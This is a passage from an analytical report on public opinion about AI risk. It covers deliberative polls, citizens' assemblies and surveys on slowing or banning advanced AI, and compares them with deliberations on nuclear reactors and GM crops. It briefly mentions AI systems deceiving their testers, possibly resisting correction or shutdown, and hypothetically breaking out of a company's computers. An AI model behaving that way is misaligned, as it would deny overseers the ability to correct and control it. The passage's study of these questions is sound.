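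| Change in average support, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Participants | Controls | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (could be chance) |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In Germany, subtracting the control group's change removes about half of the fall, and the rest is too small to rule out chance. In the United States, it removes more than a third. People in the control groups may have changed their answers because they saw news about privacy or thought again about a question they had first answered in a hurry.

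Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so deliberation seems to have changed some opinions. The evidence is weakest in the United States, where four of the 36 differences were significant. If the proposals were independent of one another, chance would produce four or more about one time in ten.

A significant difference can also overstate a forum's effect. The largest German effect, 1.0 point, was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. More than half of it came from a fall in the control group's ratings, which had started 0.7 points above the participants'. If that starting gap was partly due to chance, the two groups would have tended to move closer together even without a forum.

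Chang and colleagues compare participants with controls on the 36 proposals but publish no control figure for the headline result about AI's positive impact, so we can't subtract the controls' change from the participants'. The true effect in the United States could be smaller than 4.6 points, or larger if the controls became less positive.

It is still possible to test a simple case, in which the controls' average did not change at all. Subtracting zero would leave the rise at 4.6 points, but it would add the control group's own random error. With 393 participants and 238 controls whose individual answers varied equally, the uncertainty would grow by a factor of:

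√(1 + 393/238) = 1.63

Statisticians measure this uncertainty in standard errors, and a result usually counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The American rise was significant at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level, so it was between 1.96 and 2.58 standard errors from zero. Dividing those figures by 1.63 gives between 1.2 and 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant.

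| Thought AI had a positive impact | Before | After | Change | Standard errors from zero, if the controls' average did not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 | At least 2.1 |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Only the Spanish rise would pass the test. Opinion may also have shifted elsewhere, because the same pattern has recurred in later forums. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists results on this question from ten national samples between 2023 and 2025. The positive share rose in all ten, by between 1 point (South Africa) and 12 points (Turkey). If rises and falls had been equally likely, all ten would rise about one time in a thousand.

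Taking part in a forum therefore seems to make people more positive about AI's effect on their own lives, including their work, but perhaps not because of the arguments. Many participants tried a chatbot for the first time around the event. In the United States, the share who had ever used one rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that usage in Turkey rose from nearly 70 to 84 percent in the 2024 forum. Someone who finds a new tool useful can report a more positive impact on their life without changing their mind about any risk.

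### How views move inside the groups

An average can stay the same while many people change their minds in opposite directions. Goyal and colleagues measured this with "opinion mixing", which is how much deliberation changes the order of participants from least to most supportive. If everyone becomes one point more supportive, the average rises but the order stays the same, so there is no mixing. There is a lot of mixing if supporters and opponents swap places, even though the average may not move.

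Their measure, Kendall's τ (tau), compares every pair of people. Suppose Anna supports a proposal more than Ben does before the event. If she still does afterwards, the pair has kept its order. The measure is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed it, so it is 1 if every pair kept its order and about 0 if the second answers are unrelated to the first.

On the typical question in the 2023 forum, τ was 0.385 for controls and 0.327 for participants. The share of pairs that kept their order is (1 + τ)/2, which gives 69 percent for controls and 66 percent for participants. Deliberation increased mixing on 41 of the 44 questions, but the effect was small. Most of the mixing among participants would have happened if they had answered the questionnaire twice without deliberating.

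That result also bears on ordinary polls. Individual answers about AI chatbots changed a good deal even without new information, with about three pairs in ten reversing order among controls. Philip Converse would have attributed this to people answering at random, and Christopher Achen to imprecise questions.

Deliberation did not reliably produce agreement either. In the 2023 forum, participants' views usually moved closer together, but they moved apart on four of the 44 questions. An earlier Meta forum, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. Disagreement among them grew on 28 of 71 questions, compared with only two in the control group. People who deliberated about extinction could also end up further apart, which would not necessarily mean the event had failed.

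To study what makes people change their opinions, Goyal and colleagues analyzed a 2021 event in which 617 people connected with American colleges discussed political and climate reforms in 116 groups. An AI model rated 6,232 statements by how much they supported the proposal, whether they offered new ideas, and whether they included examples or anecdotes.

Opinions shifted towards the side speakers favoured. When the average statement was one step more supportive on a three-step scale, the group's support for the proposal rose by an extra 1.6 points out of 10. People who said nothing about the proposal shifted by 1.2 points. The link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

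This event had no control group, and its participants may have spoken in favour of proposals because the briefing materials had already persuaded them. Goyal and colleagues call examples and anecdotes "justification", but a vivid story can be misleading, so the result doesn't show that the best arguments are the most persuasive. It also suggests a difficulty for any discussion of extinction, because nobody can give an example of AI causing it. Speakers might instead rely on films or on smaller incidents that may not resemble it.

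### Deliberative polls on public services, regulation and AI agents

In a 2022 Norwegian poll, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues asked about a very different use of AI, in government decisions on where to resettle refugees, whom to place in a welfare-to-work programme and whom to release on parole. The abstract in the Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law's *Science and Technology* reports that participants similarly became more supportive overall of using AI in these decisions after learning about them. The poll had a control group, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between well-informed and badly informed people.

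This seems to conflict with the survey for the Future of Life Institute, in which people who scored high on a quiz were more likely to see extinction as a reason not to build superhuman AI, but the two studies asked about different things. A person can learn that software helps a parole board and approve of it, then learn that AI systems have deceived their testers and become more worried about superhuman AI. What people learn may affect their views more than how much they learn. The Norwegian participants both read about the cases and discussed them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of discussion.

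In October 2025, Stanford brought Americans together to discuss the proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants and 273 controls from across the country, plus 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. The page describes the design and topics but gives no before-and-after figures.

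When a poll with groups of these sizes compares participants' final answers with controls', it can detect only large effects. The margin of error on the difference is about 9 points for the national groups and 18 points for the Colorado groups. Comparing each person's first and second answers can reduce this margin.

People who deliberate together influence one another, so each adds less information than an independent respondent would. If *m* people share a group and the correlation between their answers is *r*, the effective sample size is the number of participants divided by a design effect of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For groups of ten and a modest correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, so 202 participants give about as much precision as 139 independent respondents.

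The participants' conclusions also apply to a law that has since changed. Colorado narrowed it in 2026, and companies that use these systems no longer have to complete a lengthy impact assessment (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). The participants' considered opinions about the old rules may not carry over to the new ones.

The forum closest to the worry about losing control of AI took place in November 2025, when 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. *People Shaping AI* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide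 Forum on AI Agents* both summarise these findings in words and don't show how far opinions moved.

Participants considered a user's control over a purchase or a medical task, not humanity's control over AI. The safeguard they wanted also works only if an agent waits for approval. The argument for extinction risk concerns systems that might resist correction, and someone who accepted it might trust this safeguard less.

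Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said another forum on agents, with more companies, would follow later in 2026. A seminar notice in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Information Technology* calls a 2026 forum "recently completed" but links to the account of the November 2025 event, so it may refer to that one.

### Whether deliberation makes people less worried

People can become more positive about AI and more aware of its faults in the same weekend, so these polls don't establish that worry about AI fades as people learn more, even though most of them point in that direction. In the 2023 forum, optimism rose most in Spain. Yet the share of Spanish participants who agreed that chatbots copy biases from their training data rose from 52.6 to 63.9 percent, and the share who saw a threat to privacy and data security rose from 66.2 to 73.6 percent.

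Greater optimism can also go with a stronger demand for rules. In November 2025, Meta and Stanford held another forum, in which 319 Americans discussed glasses with built-in AI.

| American participants in the 2025 forum on AI glasses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact on my life | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| There should be no rules on using AI glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| Oppose glasses that decide by themselves when to record | 54.7% | 72.7% |
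| I should control when the glasses process my surroundings and record | 72.5% | 85.5% |

After the event, participants wanted more rules and more human control, as every row but the first shows. The first row alone would suggest that they had become more relaxed. Some of these changes came from people who had no opinion at first. On the question about glasses that record by themselves, the share who didn't know or didn't answer fell from 13.3 to 3.9 percent. The forum had a control group, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares that group's answers with the participants' only before the event, so these changes, too, are not adjusted for any change in the control group.

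Before deliberating, 49.8 percent of Americans in the 2023 forum thought AI had a positive impact, but only 38.2 percent did in 2025. That fall of 11.6 points is larger than the 9-point gain during the 2025 weekend. The two samples may have differed, but two years of news and experience seem able to move opinion at least as much as a deliberative poll.

Sponsorship is another reason for caution. Meta was interested in public opinion on products it sells or plans to sell, and the forum on agents also involved Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere. Nothing suggests that the companies altered the results. Stanford ran the events, and outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the materials on agents for balance. The companies' interests are more visible in the choice of subject. One of the forum's guiding questions was "Where do users see the most value in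 AI agents?" That is a sensible question for a company designing a product, but it leads people to think about benefits and doesn't require them to consider whether the product should exist.

Participants also learned less about the technology than the phrase "considered opinion" might suggest. After the 2023 weekend, 37 percent of the American participants could pick an accurate definition of how chatbots work, up from 30 percent. In the 2025 forum, the share who knew what frontier AI is rose from 51 to 79 percent, but only 13 percent knew what kind of data language models use. This limited understanding of how AI works may matter more for extinction risk than for a topic like privacy settings, because the argument about extinction depends on how developers train AI systems and why a system might end up with the wrong goals.

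The polls suggest that learning about everyday uses of AI and discussing them with others tends to make people somewhat more positive about those uses without making them want fewer safeguards. This is some evidence that the public would not turn against AI in general if it knew more. But it is weak evidence about fear of extinction, because a person can expect a chatbot to be useful at work next year and still fear what a far more capable system might do later.

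### No deliberative poll on extinction

No deliberative poll appears to have addressed whether AI could cause human extinction or escape human control. The titles in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* cover chatbots, agents and, in Taiwan, the use of AI to improve the reliability of information. The Norwegian poll and the one on Colorado's law dealt with decisions about individuals. Whether deliberation would make people more or less worried about extinction is therefore untested.

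The outcome is hard to predict from other evidence. The audience at Harvard became more worried, counterarguments seemed to lower people's estimates in the AI Impacts survey, and the forecasters who argued for months hardly changed their views.

A useful deliberative poll would ask participants how concerned they are about AI extinction risk and how likely they think extinction is by a given date. It would put the same questions to a control group and repeat them some months later. People from both sides of the debate would need to agree on the briefing, as the Forecasting Research Institute recruited both sides for its adversarial collaboration. The organisers would have to publish the control group's answers to every question, including the headline one.

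Such a poll would also need to be fairly large. It would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between participants' and controls' final answers, and nearly 1,600 in each to detect a 5-point difference. The American part of the 2023 forum had 393 participants and 238 controls.

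## Compare with citizens' assemblies and other hazardous technologies

Citizens' assemblies produce recommendations, and their organisers seldom ask members how worried they are before and after taking part. The results therefore usually show what the group wanted done but not how many members feared extinction.

If an assembly doesn't mention extinction risk, it is hard to know why. The members may have considered the risk and dismissed it. But the organisers may also have asked about something else, the speakers may not have raised it, or the members may have seen nothing their own government could do about it.

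### Three randomly selected panels on AI

The People's Panel on AI met in November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit in Britain. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI* reports that the Sortition Foundation randomly selected 11 people to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders and ethnicities. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023), the panel's task was to give a verdict on AI and make recommendations to government, industry, civil society and academia.

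Over four days, the members tried ChatGPT, questioned scientists and policy specialists, and watched a recording of the summit's closing session. They also attended talks at the AI Fringe, a series of events organised to broaden the discussion beyond the summit's focus on the most advanced AI. Much of what the panel heard therefore came from a programme meant to cover subjects other than extreme risks.

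The panel's seven recommendations include a global governing body for AI, a central role for citizens in national decisions, and training for workers, but none mentions extinction or loss of control. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) also lists subjects the members wanted to hear more about, including practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. They evidently took some kind of catastrophe seriously and thought the week's events had neglected it.

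A facilitator reported that some members left with fewer fears. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, suggests this was because learning what AI could not do made people more hopeful. For example, many were surprised that ChatGPT had no information about events after January 2022. Chatbots can now look up the day's news, so this particular reassurance no longer applies.

Eleven people are also too few to include every minority view reliably. In the Rethink Priorities survey, an estimated 9 percent of British adults named AI, without prompting, as a likely cause of extinction. A random group of 11 would include none of them about a third of the time (0.91^11 = 0.35). For a group of 60, the chance is less than 1 percent.

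Belgium held a panel of that size in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The presidency's report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), says that the organisers invited 16,200 randomly selected people, of whom 1,170 volunteered. They drew 60 of the volunteers by lot to match targets for age, region, education and other characteristics, and included extra people aged 16 to 24.

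The panel met for three weekends to discuss how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. Members saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications, then heard from experts in universities, business and government. The organisers left technical descriptions of how AI works out of the discussions because they saw the members' expertise as social and human. As a result, members had little basis for assessing the argument for extinction risk.

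None of the panel's nine key messages concerns extinction. The closest are a demand that people stay involved throughout important decisions made with AI, including in war, and a call for global agreements like those on nuclear weapons. Members also wanted Europe to invest more in AI and develop it quickly, which suggests they did not fear that more powerful AI might kill everyone.

Unusually, the organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end.

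| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The fall in worry is probably too large to be chance. Fifty-seven members stayed to the end, and if their individual changes had a standard deviation of about one point, the margin of error on the average change would be about 0.26 points (1.96/√57). But the organisers report no control group, so the deliberation may not have caused the whole fall.

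The scores also fit poorly with what the members wrote. Their agreement that AI threatens employment fell to 1.5, yet in their first key message they warned of unemployment, lower pay and threats to many professions. They may have worried less because they thought governments could manage these problems, rather than because they thought the problems were small. The fall in worry is weak evidence about how they would have judged extinction risk.

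The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland gives the clearest sign that a worry can be common among the public and still be missing from an assembly's proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a 2025 survey sent to 7,000 random addresses, which 734 people answered. Of these, 63 percent were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59 percent for job losses and 81 percent for malicious uses such as hacking.

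Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3 percent of all choices. Data protection received 36.4 percent, and 68 percent of respondents had chosen it, so the share of respondents who chose preventing uncontrolled AI was about:

68 × (21.3/36.4) = 40 percent

The organisers then drew 40 people at random from the 177 respondents willing to take part, weighting the draw to make the group resemble the population. The members met for four days in November 2025. They identified the most important issues themselves, rather than answering a set question, and drafted proposals for society and policymakers.

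None of the 20 proposals that EPFL counts directly addresses uncontrollable AI. They deal with research funding, a federal AI office, education, support for workers, copyright, labels for human-made work, ethical standards and cybercrime. The report's preamble comes closest. It sums up the members' attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master" and calls for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself.

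The assembly's procedure is a likelier explanation for this than a lack of worried members. If the 40 members resembled the survey respondents, about 25 of them were very or extremely concerned about uncontrollable AI when they applied. But members had to reduce eight groups of issues to five and then write proposals that Swiss institutions could carry out, although companies in other countries build the most powerful systems. The speakers included an AI professor from EPFL, which organised the assembly, and two members of parliament who discussed digital sovereignty, security and regulation. EPFL's outline of the hearings lists no session on catastrophic risk.

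In an exit questionnaire, members reported a more favourable view of AI than before, as participants in the deliberative polls did. EPFL calls the change statistically significant but doesn't give its size in the main report.

### Other public exercises on AI

Organisers sometimes use the word "assembly" for events without random selection or without much discussion. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to influence technology, ran what it called an "alignment assembly" with OpenAI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that 1,000 Americans, recruited to match the population on age, gender, income and region, completed a sentence about what mattered most to them in making AI safe. They chose between two possible endings at a time and could add their own.

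The highest-ranked of the 136 statements was a warning against relying too much on a technology that people don't understand. The lowest-ranked was a call to remove regulations and let AI "run wild". But participants ranked the statements on a website, working alone, so the exercise was closer to a poll than to a citizens' assembly.

The rules also excluded some of the most negative opinions. Moderators removed statements they considered impossible to act on, and gave the example "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Someone who feared extinction might well have written that. Even so, one of the six participants who later met OpenAI feared that AI would become better than people at every decision, and that people would lose control over their lives by relying on it. This would happen gradually, without machines rebelling.

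In spring 2026, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public met for a day in Edinburgh. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls this a stakeholder assembly, because many participants came from organisations with an interest in the subject. They discussed skills, computing infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight, and recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. They also wanted long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the university hosts. The university's account doesn't mention extinction.

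One group did discuss extinction directly, in an "AI Risk Inquiry" that the peace organisation Project Save the World held over five weeks in late 2025. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records 15 paying registrants, eight of whom appear in the final session. The moderator, Metta Spencer, described warnings by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell that AI might escape human control and even cause extinction, then asked how worried the group was. One participant answered, "We should be very worried", and others agreed that the threat was serious.

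According to Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026), the group wanted developers to design AI that defers to people, and considered a pause in development ideal but unrealistic. People who pay to study AI risk with a peace organisation are probably more worried than the public, and Spencer named no expert on the other side when she asked the question. Still, the inquiry shows that ordinary people can discuss extinction for several weeks and disagree about practical matters, such as whether companies should let anyone download their models.

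No citizens' assembly appears to have had superintelligence or catastrophic AI risk as its main subject. The format is well tested, since organisers have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar events worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* only proposes randomly selected bodies to oversee artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). The best evidence of what people conclude when they deliberate about a technology's dangers comes from deliberations on older technologies.

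### South Korea's decision on two nuclear reactors

In 2017, South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, wanted to phase out nuclear power and halted work on two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The project was 28.8 percent complete and had cost $1.4 billion. After an outcry, Moon left the decision to a deliberative poll. Participedia, an online database of public participation, describes the poll in detail.

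A government-appointed committee surveyed about 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were interested in taking part. It selected 500 of them at random, balancing the group by gender, age and opinion on the reactors. During the 33-day process, participants received a 70-page book in which supporters and opponents each wrote a chapter, with the order of the chapters reversed in half of the copies. Participants also watched online lectures, and 471 of them completed a final three-day meeting with presentations, small-group discussions and questions to both sides.

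The committee's published results show how opinion moved.

| What should happen to the reactors | First survey | Start of final meeting | End of final meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| Cancel them | 27.6% | 30.7% | 39.4% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | 3.3% |

When everyone had to choose a side, 59.5 percent favoured finishing the reactors. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reports that support rose in every age group. VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* gives a margin of error of 3.6 points, so the majority was not due to chance.

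But support for cancelling the reactors rose too. Among people who had an opinion in the first survey, 57 percent already wanted to finish them (36.6/64.2), so the balance between the two sides moved by only two or three points. The deliberation mainly helped undecided people choose, and they split in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided. Some of the change might have happened without it, because the two sides debated on national television during the same period.

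The participants still worried about nuclear power. They gave safety an average importance of 6.7 out of 7, higher than any other consideration, and 53.2 percent wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. A pollster who had asked only whether they were concerned about nuclear safety would probably have found that a large majority were, and could easily have predicted the vote incorrectly.

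Kim and Yim, who work in nuclear engineering, argue in *Compensation to Local Residents* (2018) that what participants heard last influenced some of their answers. In the final survey, participants wrote what the government should do after the decision, and the researchers counted 189 mentions of local residents, businesses and land. Earlier materials had hardly covered these subjects, but opponents of the reactors had spoken movingly about local people's health and displacement just before the survey. Kim and Yim may be right, but 119 of the 189 mentions came in answers about what to do if the government cancelled the reactors. Participants could have worked out for themselves that local people would then lose jobs and income. The opponents also lost the vote despite their emotional presentation.

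### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

In 2003, the British government had to decide whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It paid for a six-week national debate called GM Nation, run by an independent steering board. Anyone could attend one of several hundred local meetings or complete a feedback form on paper or online. The board received about 37,000 forms, and more than half of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

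People who attend a meeting about GM crops probably care about them more than most, so the board also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue and divided them into ten groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members looked into the subject in between. As they learned more, they became more uneasy about the risks of GM crops and more opposed to growing them soon, but they also became more willing to accept some possible benefits, such as new medicines and help for poorer countries.

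These groups are the best evidence that engagement hardened people's doubts, because comparing the feedback forms with the general public's views can't separate the effect of engagement from the effect of who chose to take part. But the groups included only 77 people, and there was no control group. Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues, who independently evaluated the debate, surveyed 1,363 people afterward and found that 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither. Unease was widespread, but outright opposition was much less common than the feedback forms suggested.

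### Why opinion moved in opposite directions

The results differed partly because the two groups faced different choices. The Koreans had to decide whether to finish two half-built reactors, and cancelling them would waste money and remove a future source of electricity. Britain had no commercial GM crops, so shoppers and most farmers would lose nothing they already had by refusing them. When the Koreans considered the long-term future of nuclear power, with no half-built reactors at stake, most wanted less of it.

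People may also have seen the benefits differently. Electricity is useful to everyone, and the Korean committee reported that a stable supply was a main reason for the vote. Many British participants thought GM crops would mainly benefit the companies that sold them.

Trust is another possible cause. British participants distrusted the companies and the government, which had wrongly reassured them in the 1990s that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was safe. Many suspected that ministers had already decided to allow the crops. Moon, by contrast, had promised to respect the Korean result. *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation* (Shin and Lee, 2021) compares two Korean deliberations on nuclear energy and argues that deliberations work better when participants expect the government to accept the outcome. Moon's promise could explain why Korean participants took the task seriously,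 but not why they chose to finish the reactors.

A deliberative poll in Japan makes it harder to attribute the difference to the technologies. In August 2012, less than 18 months after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, the government asked participants how much nuclear power Japan should use in 2030. Support for using none rose from about a third to nearly half. The technology and the basic format were the same as in South Korea, yet opinion moved against nuclear power. But Japan's participants were less representative, and the two sides of the debate played no part in the process, so the poll can't show that the recent disaster or the different question caused the shift.

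Everyday AI resembles the Korean reactors in that many people already use it and would lose something by giving it up. This may help explain why participants in panels on AI tend to become more positive. Superintelligence is more like GM crops were in Britain, because nobody depends on it yet, its long-term effects are unknown, and companies that many people distrust want to build it. In the Swiss survey, 10 percent had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 50 percent had little or none. By this analogy, people who studied superintelligence might become more worried, even though people who study chatbots become less worried.

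The analogy is limited because extinction by AI has no track record, whereas by 2017 the world had more than 60 years of experience with nuclear power stations, including several accidents that engineers could study. A country can also cancel its own reactors or keep GM crops out of its fields, but it can't protect itself from a superintelligence built elsewhere. An assembly might see the danger as serious and still oppose a national ban, because its own country would lose the benefits without becoming safer.

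### Which questions an assembly should decide

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it should accept. They could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. But assemblies shouldn't diagnose technical incidents. If an AI system broke out of a company's computers, experts would have to find the cause quickly, and sharing the details with an assembly might help someone repeat the breakout.

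This division makes sense, because technical training doesn't qualify anyone to decide what chance of everyone dying is worth taking. A member of the AI Risk Inquiry said that even a risk of 2 or 5 percent would be unacceptable. An engineer might disagree, but would have no special knowledge of how to weigh lives against benefits.

The two kinds of question are hard to separate. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how large it is, and the AI experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament disagreed widely about that. An assembly that heard only one group might reach a different conclusion from one that heard only the other, in which case whoever chose the speakers would have settled much of the question before the members arrived. If the members heard both groups, they would have to decide whom to believe, which is partly a technical judgement.

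The Korean participants made judgements of this kind after hearing opposing claims about reactor safety and energy supply. The committee asked nuclear experts to check the numbers, but not the other arguments. Ordinary people can therefore weigh a technical dispute if both sides present it and someone verifies the facts. But nobody can check the probability that AI causes extinction against evidence, as the experts could with figures about reactors.

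The political theorist Hélène Landemore objects to leaving decisions about AI to small groups of experts, officials and executives. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she argues that more people should have a say before consequential decisions are made, even where the danger is that AI escapes human control. She accepts that a worldwide series of assemblies might take too long. Her plan would begin with an online consultation through the leading AI companies' chatbots, then move to live online discussions and, if time allows, assemblies.

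Landemore's argument supports giving the public power over what companies may build, but involving more people would not help anyone find out whether a particular system would resist being switched off. Her first step also has a conflict of interest, since the companies' products would collect and summarise people's views on those companies. Landemore acknowledges that AI models can misrepresent the range of human values and that outsiders would struggle to check how a model had turned millions of answers into a document. She sees the later discussions between people as a way to correct such errors.

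An assembly on extinction risk could avoid some of these difficulties by considering several probabilities. Organisers could ask members what they would recommend if the chance of extinction this century were 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. If members agreed at each level, any remaining disagreement would be about how likely extinction is, which is a question for researchers. If they disagreed while assuming the same probability, the dispute would be about values, and more technical evidence would be unlikely to settle it.

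## Judge whether the concern gives governments a mandate

A politician who cites Quinnipiac's 73 percent as a reason to ban superintelligence is claiming that the public is worried, that it supports a ban, and that it has authorised one knowing its drawbacks. Each of the first two claims can be true while the next is false. Worried people may want safety tests rather than a ban, and people who tell a pollster they support a ban may change their minds when they learn what they would have to give up.

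A poll of a good sample can show that people are worried about AI extinction risk. To find out whether they support a policy, a pollster has to describe it and preferably offer alternatives. The public has authorised a policy only if people knew its main drawbacks and had a real chance to accept or reject it, through an election, a referendum or representatives they can vote out. A poll can't authorise a policy by itself, because respondents aren't deciding whether to adopt it.

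Governments can also act without a specific mandate. Legislatures pass many laws that few voters have heard of, and voters can remove the legislators afterwards. A mandate matters most when a policy is costly or hard to reverse, or when a politician claims that the public has already settled the question.

### What people choose when pollsters offer options

Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 Americans from 24 to 27 September 2026 which of four things AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down. The other 23 percent chose one of the two options that involved neither stopping nor slowing down, or gave no answer.

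Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) adds the first two groups together and correctly reports that nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping, but the two groups disagree about how far to go. If the options run from most to least restrictive and everyone prefers options closer to their first choice, slowing down would beat carrying on by 77 percent to at most 23. It would also beat stopping, by up to 70 percent to 30, because people who want neither would rather slow down than stop. CBS News had similarly reported a week earlier that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

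Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before that month's warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* puts the share at 63 percent in February 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 64 percent in an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans holding this view. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose, but they give no sign of a sudden surge.

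Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to intervene. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* addresses policy more directly. It reports that in February and March 2026, 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent thought it had done about the right amount and 8 percent too much. Respondents who answered "too little" didn't have to say which regulations they wanted, and some may have been thinking of deepfakes or data centres rather than extinction.

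Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 participants in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI, whose features the researchers varied at random, and chose between them. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

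People chose the safety proposals 12 points more often than the innovation proposals, or about 56 percent of the time against 44. This gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It also understates the preference for safety. If the researchers drew each proposal's features independently, both proposals in half of the pairs had the same objective, which pulls the figures towards 50 percent. Where the objectives differed, the safety proposal must have won about 62 percent of the time:

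(0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × 62) = 56 percent

A 62 to 38 preference is clear but much smaller than the majorities in ordinary polls. Some people evidently cared more about who would regulate or at what level, and others may have clicked carelessly. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to rule out chance.

The experiment is limited as evidence about extinction in two ways. First, the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not superintelligence. Second, the ratings could partly reflect a habit of approving whatever a pollster describes, which also seems to have affected the Yahoo/YouGov predictions. Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, which Lundgren and Tallberg interpret as broad support for regulation.

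The 2023 AIMS survey of American adults is an older source on support for AI slowdowns and bans. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses the survey to compare support for "soft" regulation, such as slowing development, and "strong" regulation, meaning outright bans on some advanced AI. It found broad support for regulation. People who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government were more likely to support both kinds, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to.

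The link with trust suggests a practical weakness in support for a ban, since a government would have to enforce the ban. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI across their seven countries, so the link may be specific to the United States, to 2023 or to the policies in the AIMS survey.

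### Questions that mention a cost

Support for a policy means more if the pollster has told people about a drawback. Three American polls did this.

| Poll | Drawback in the question | Chose caution | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Slower breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Not advancing rapidly "to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 80% | About 20% |
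| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |

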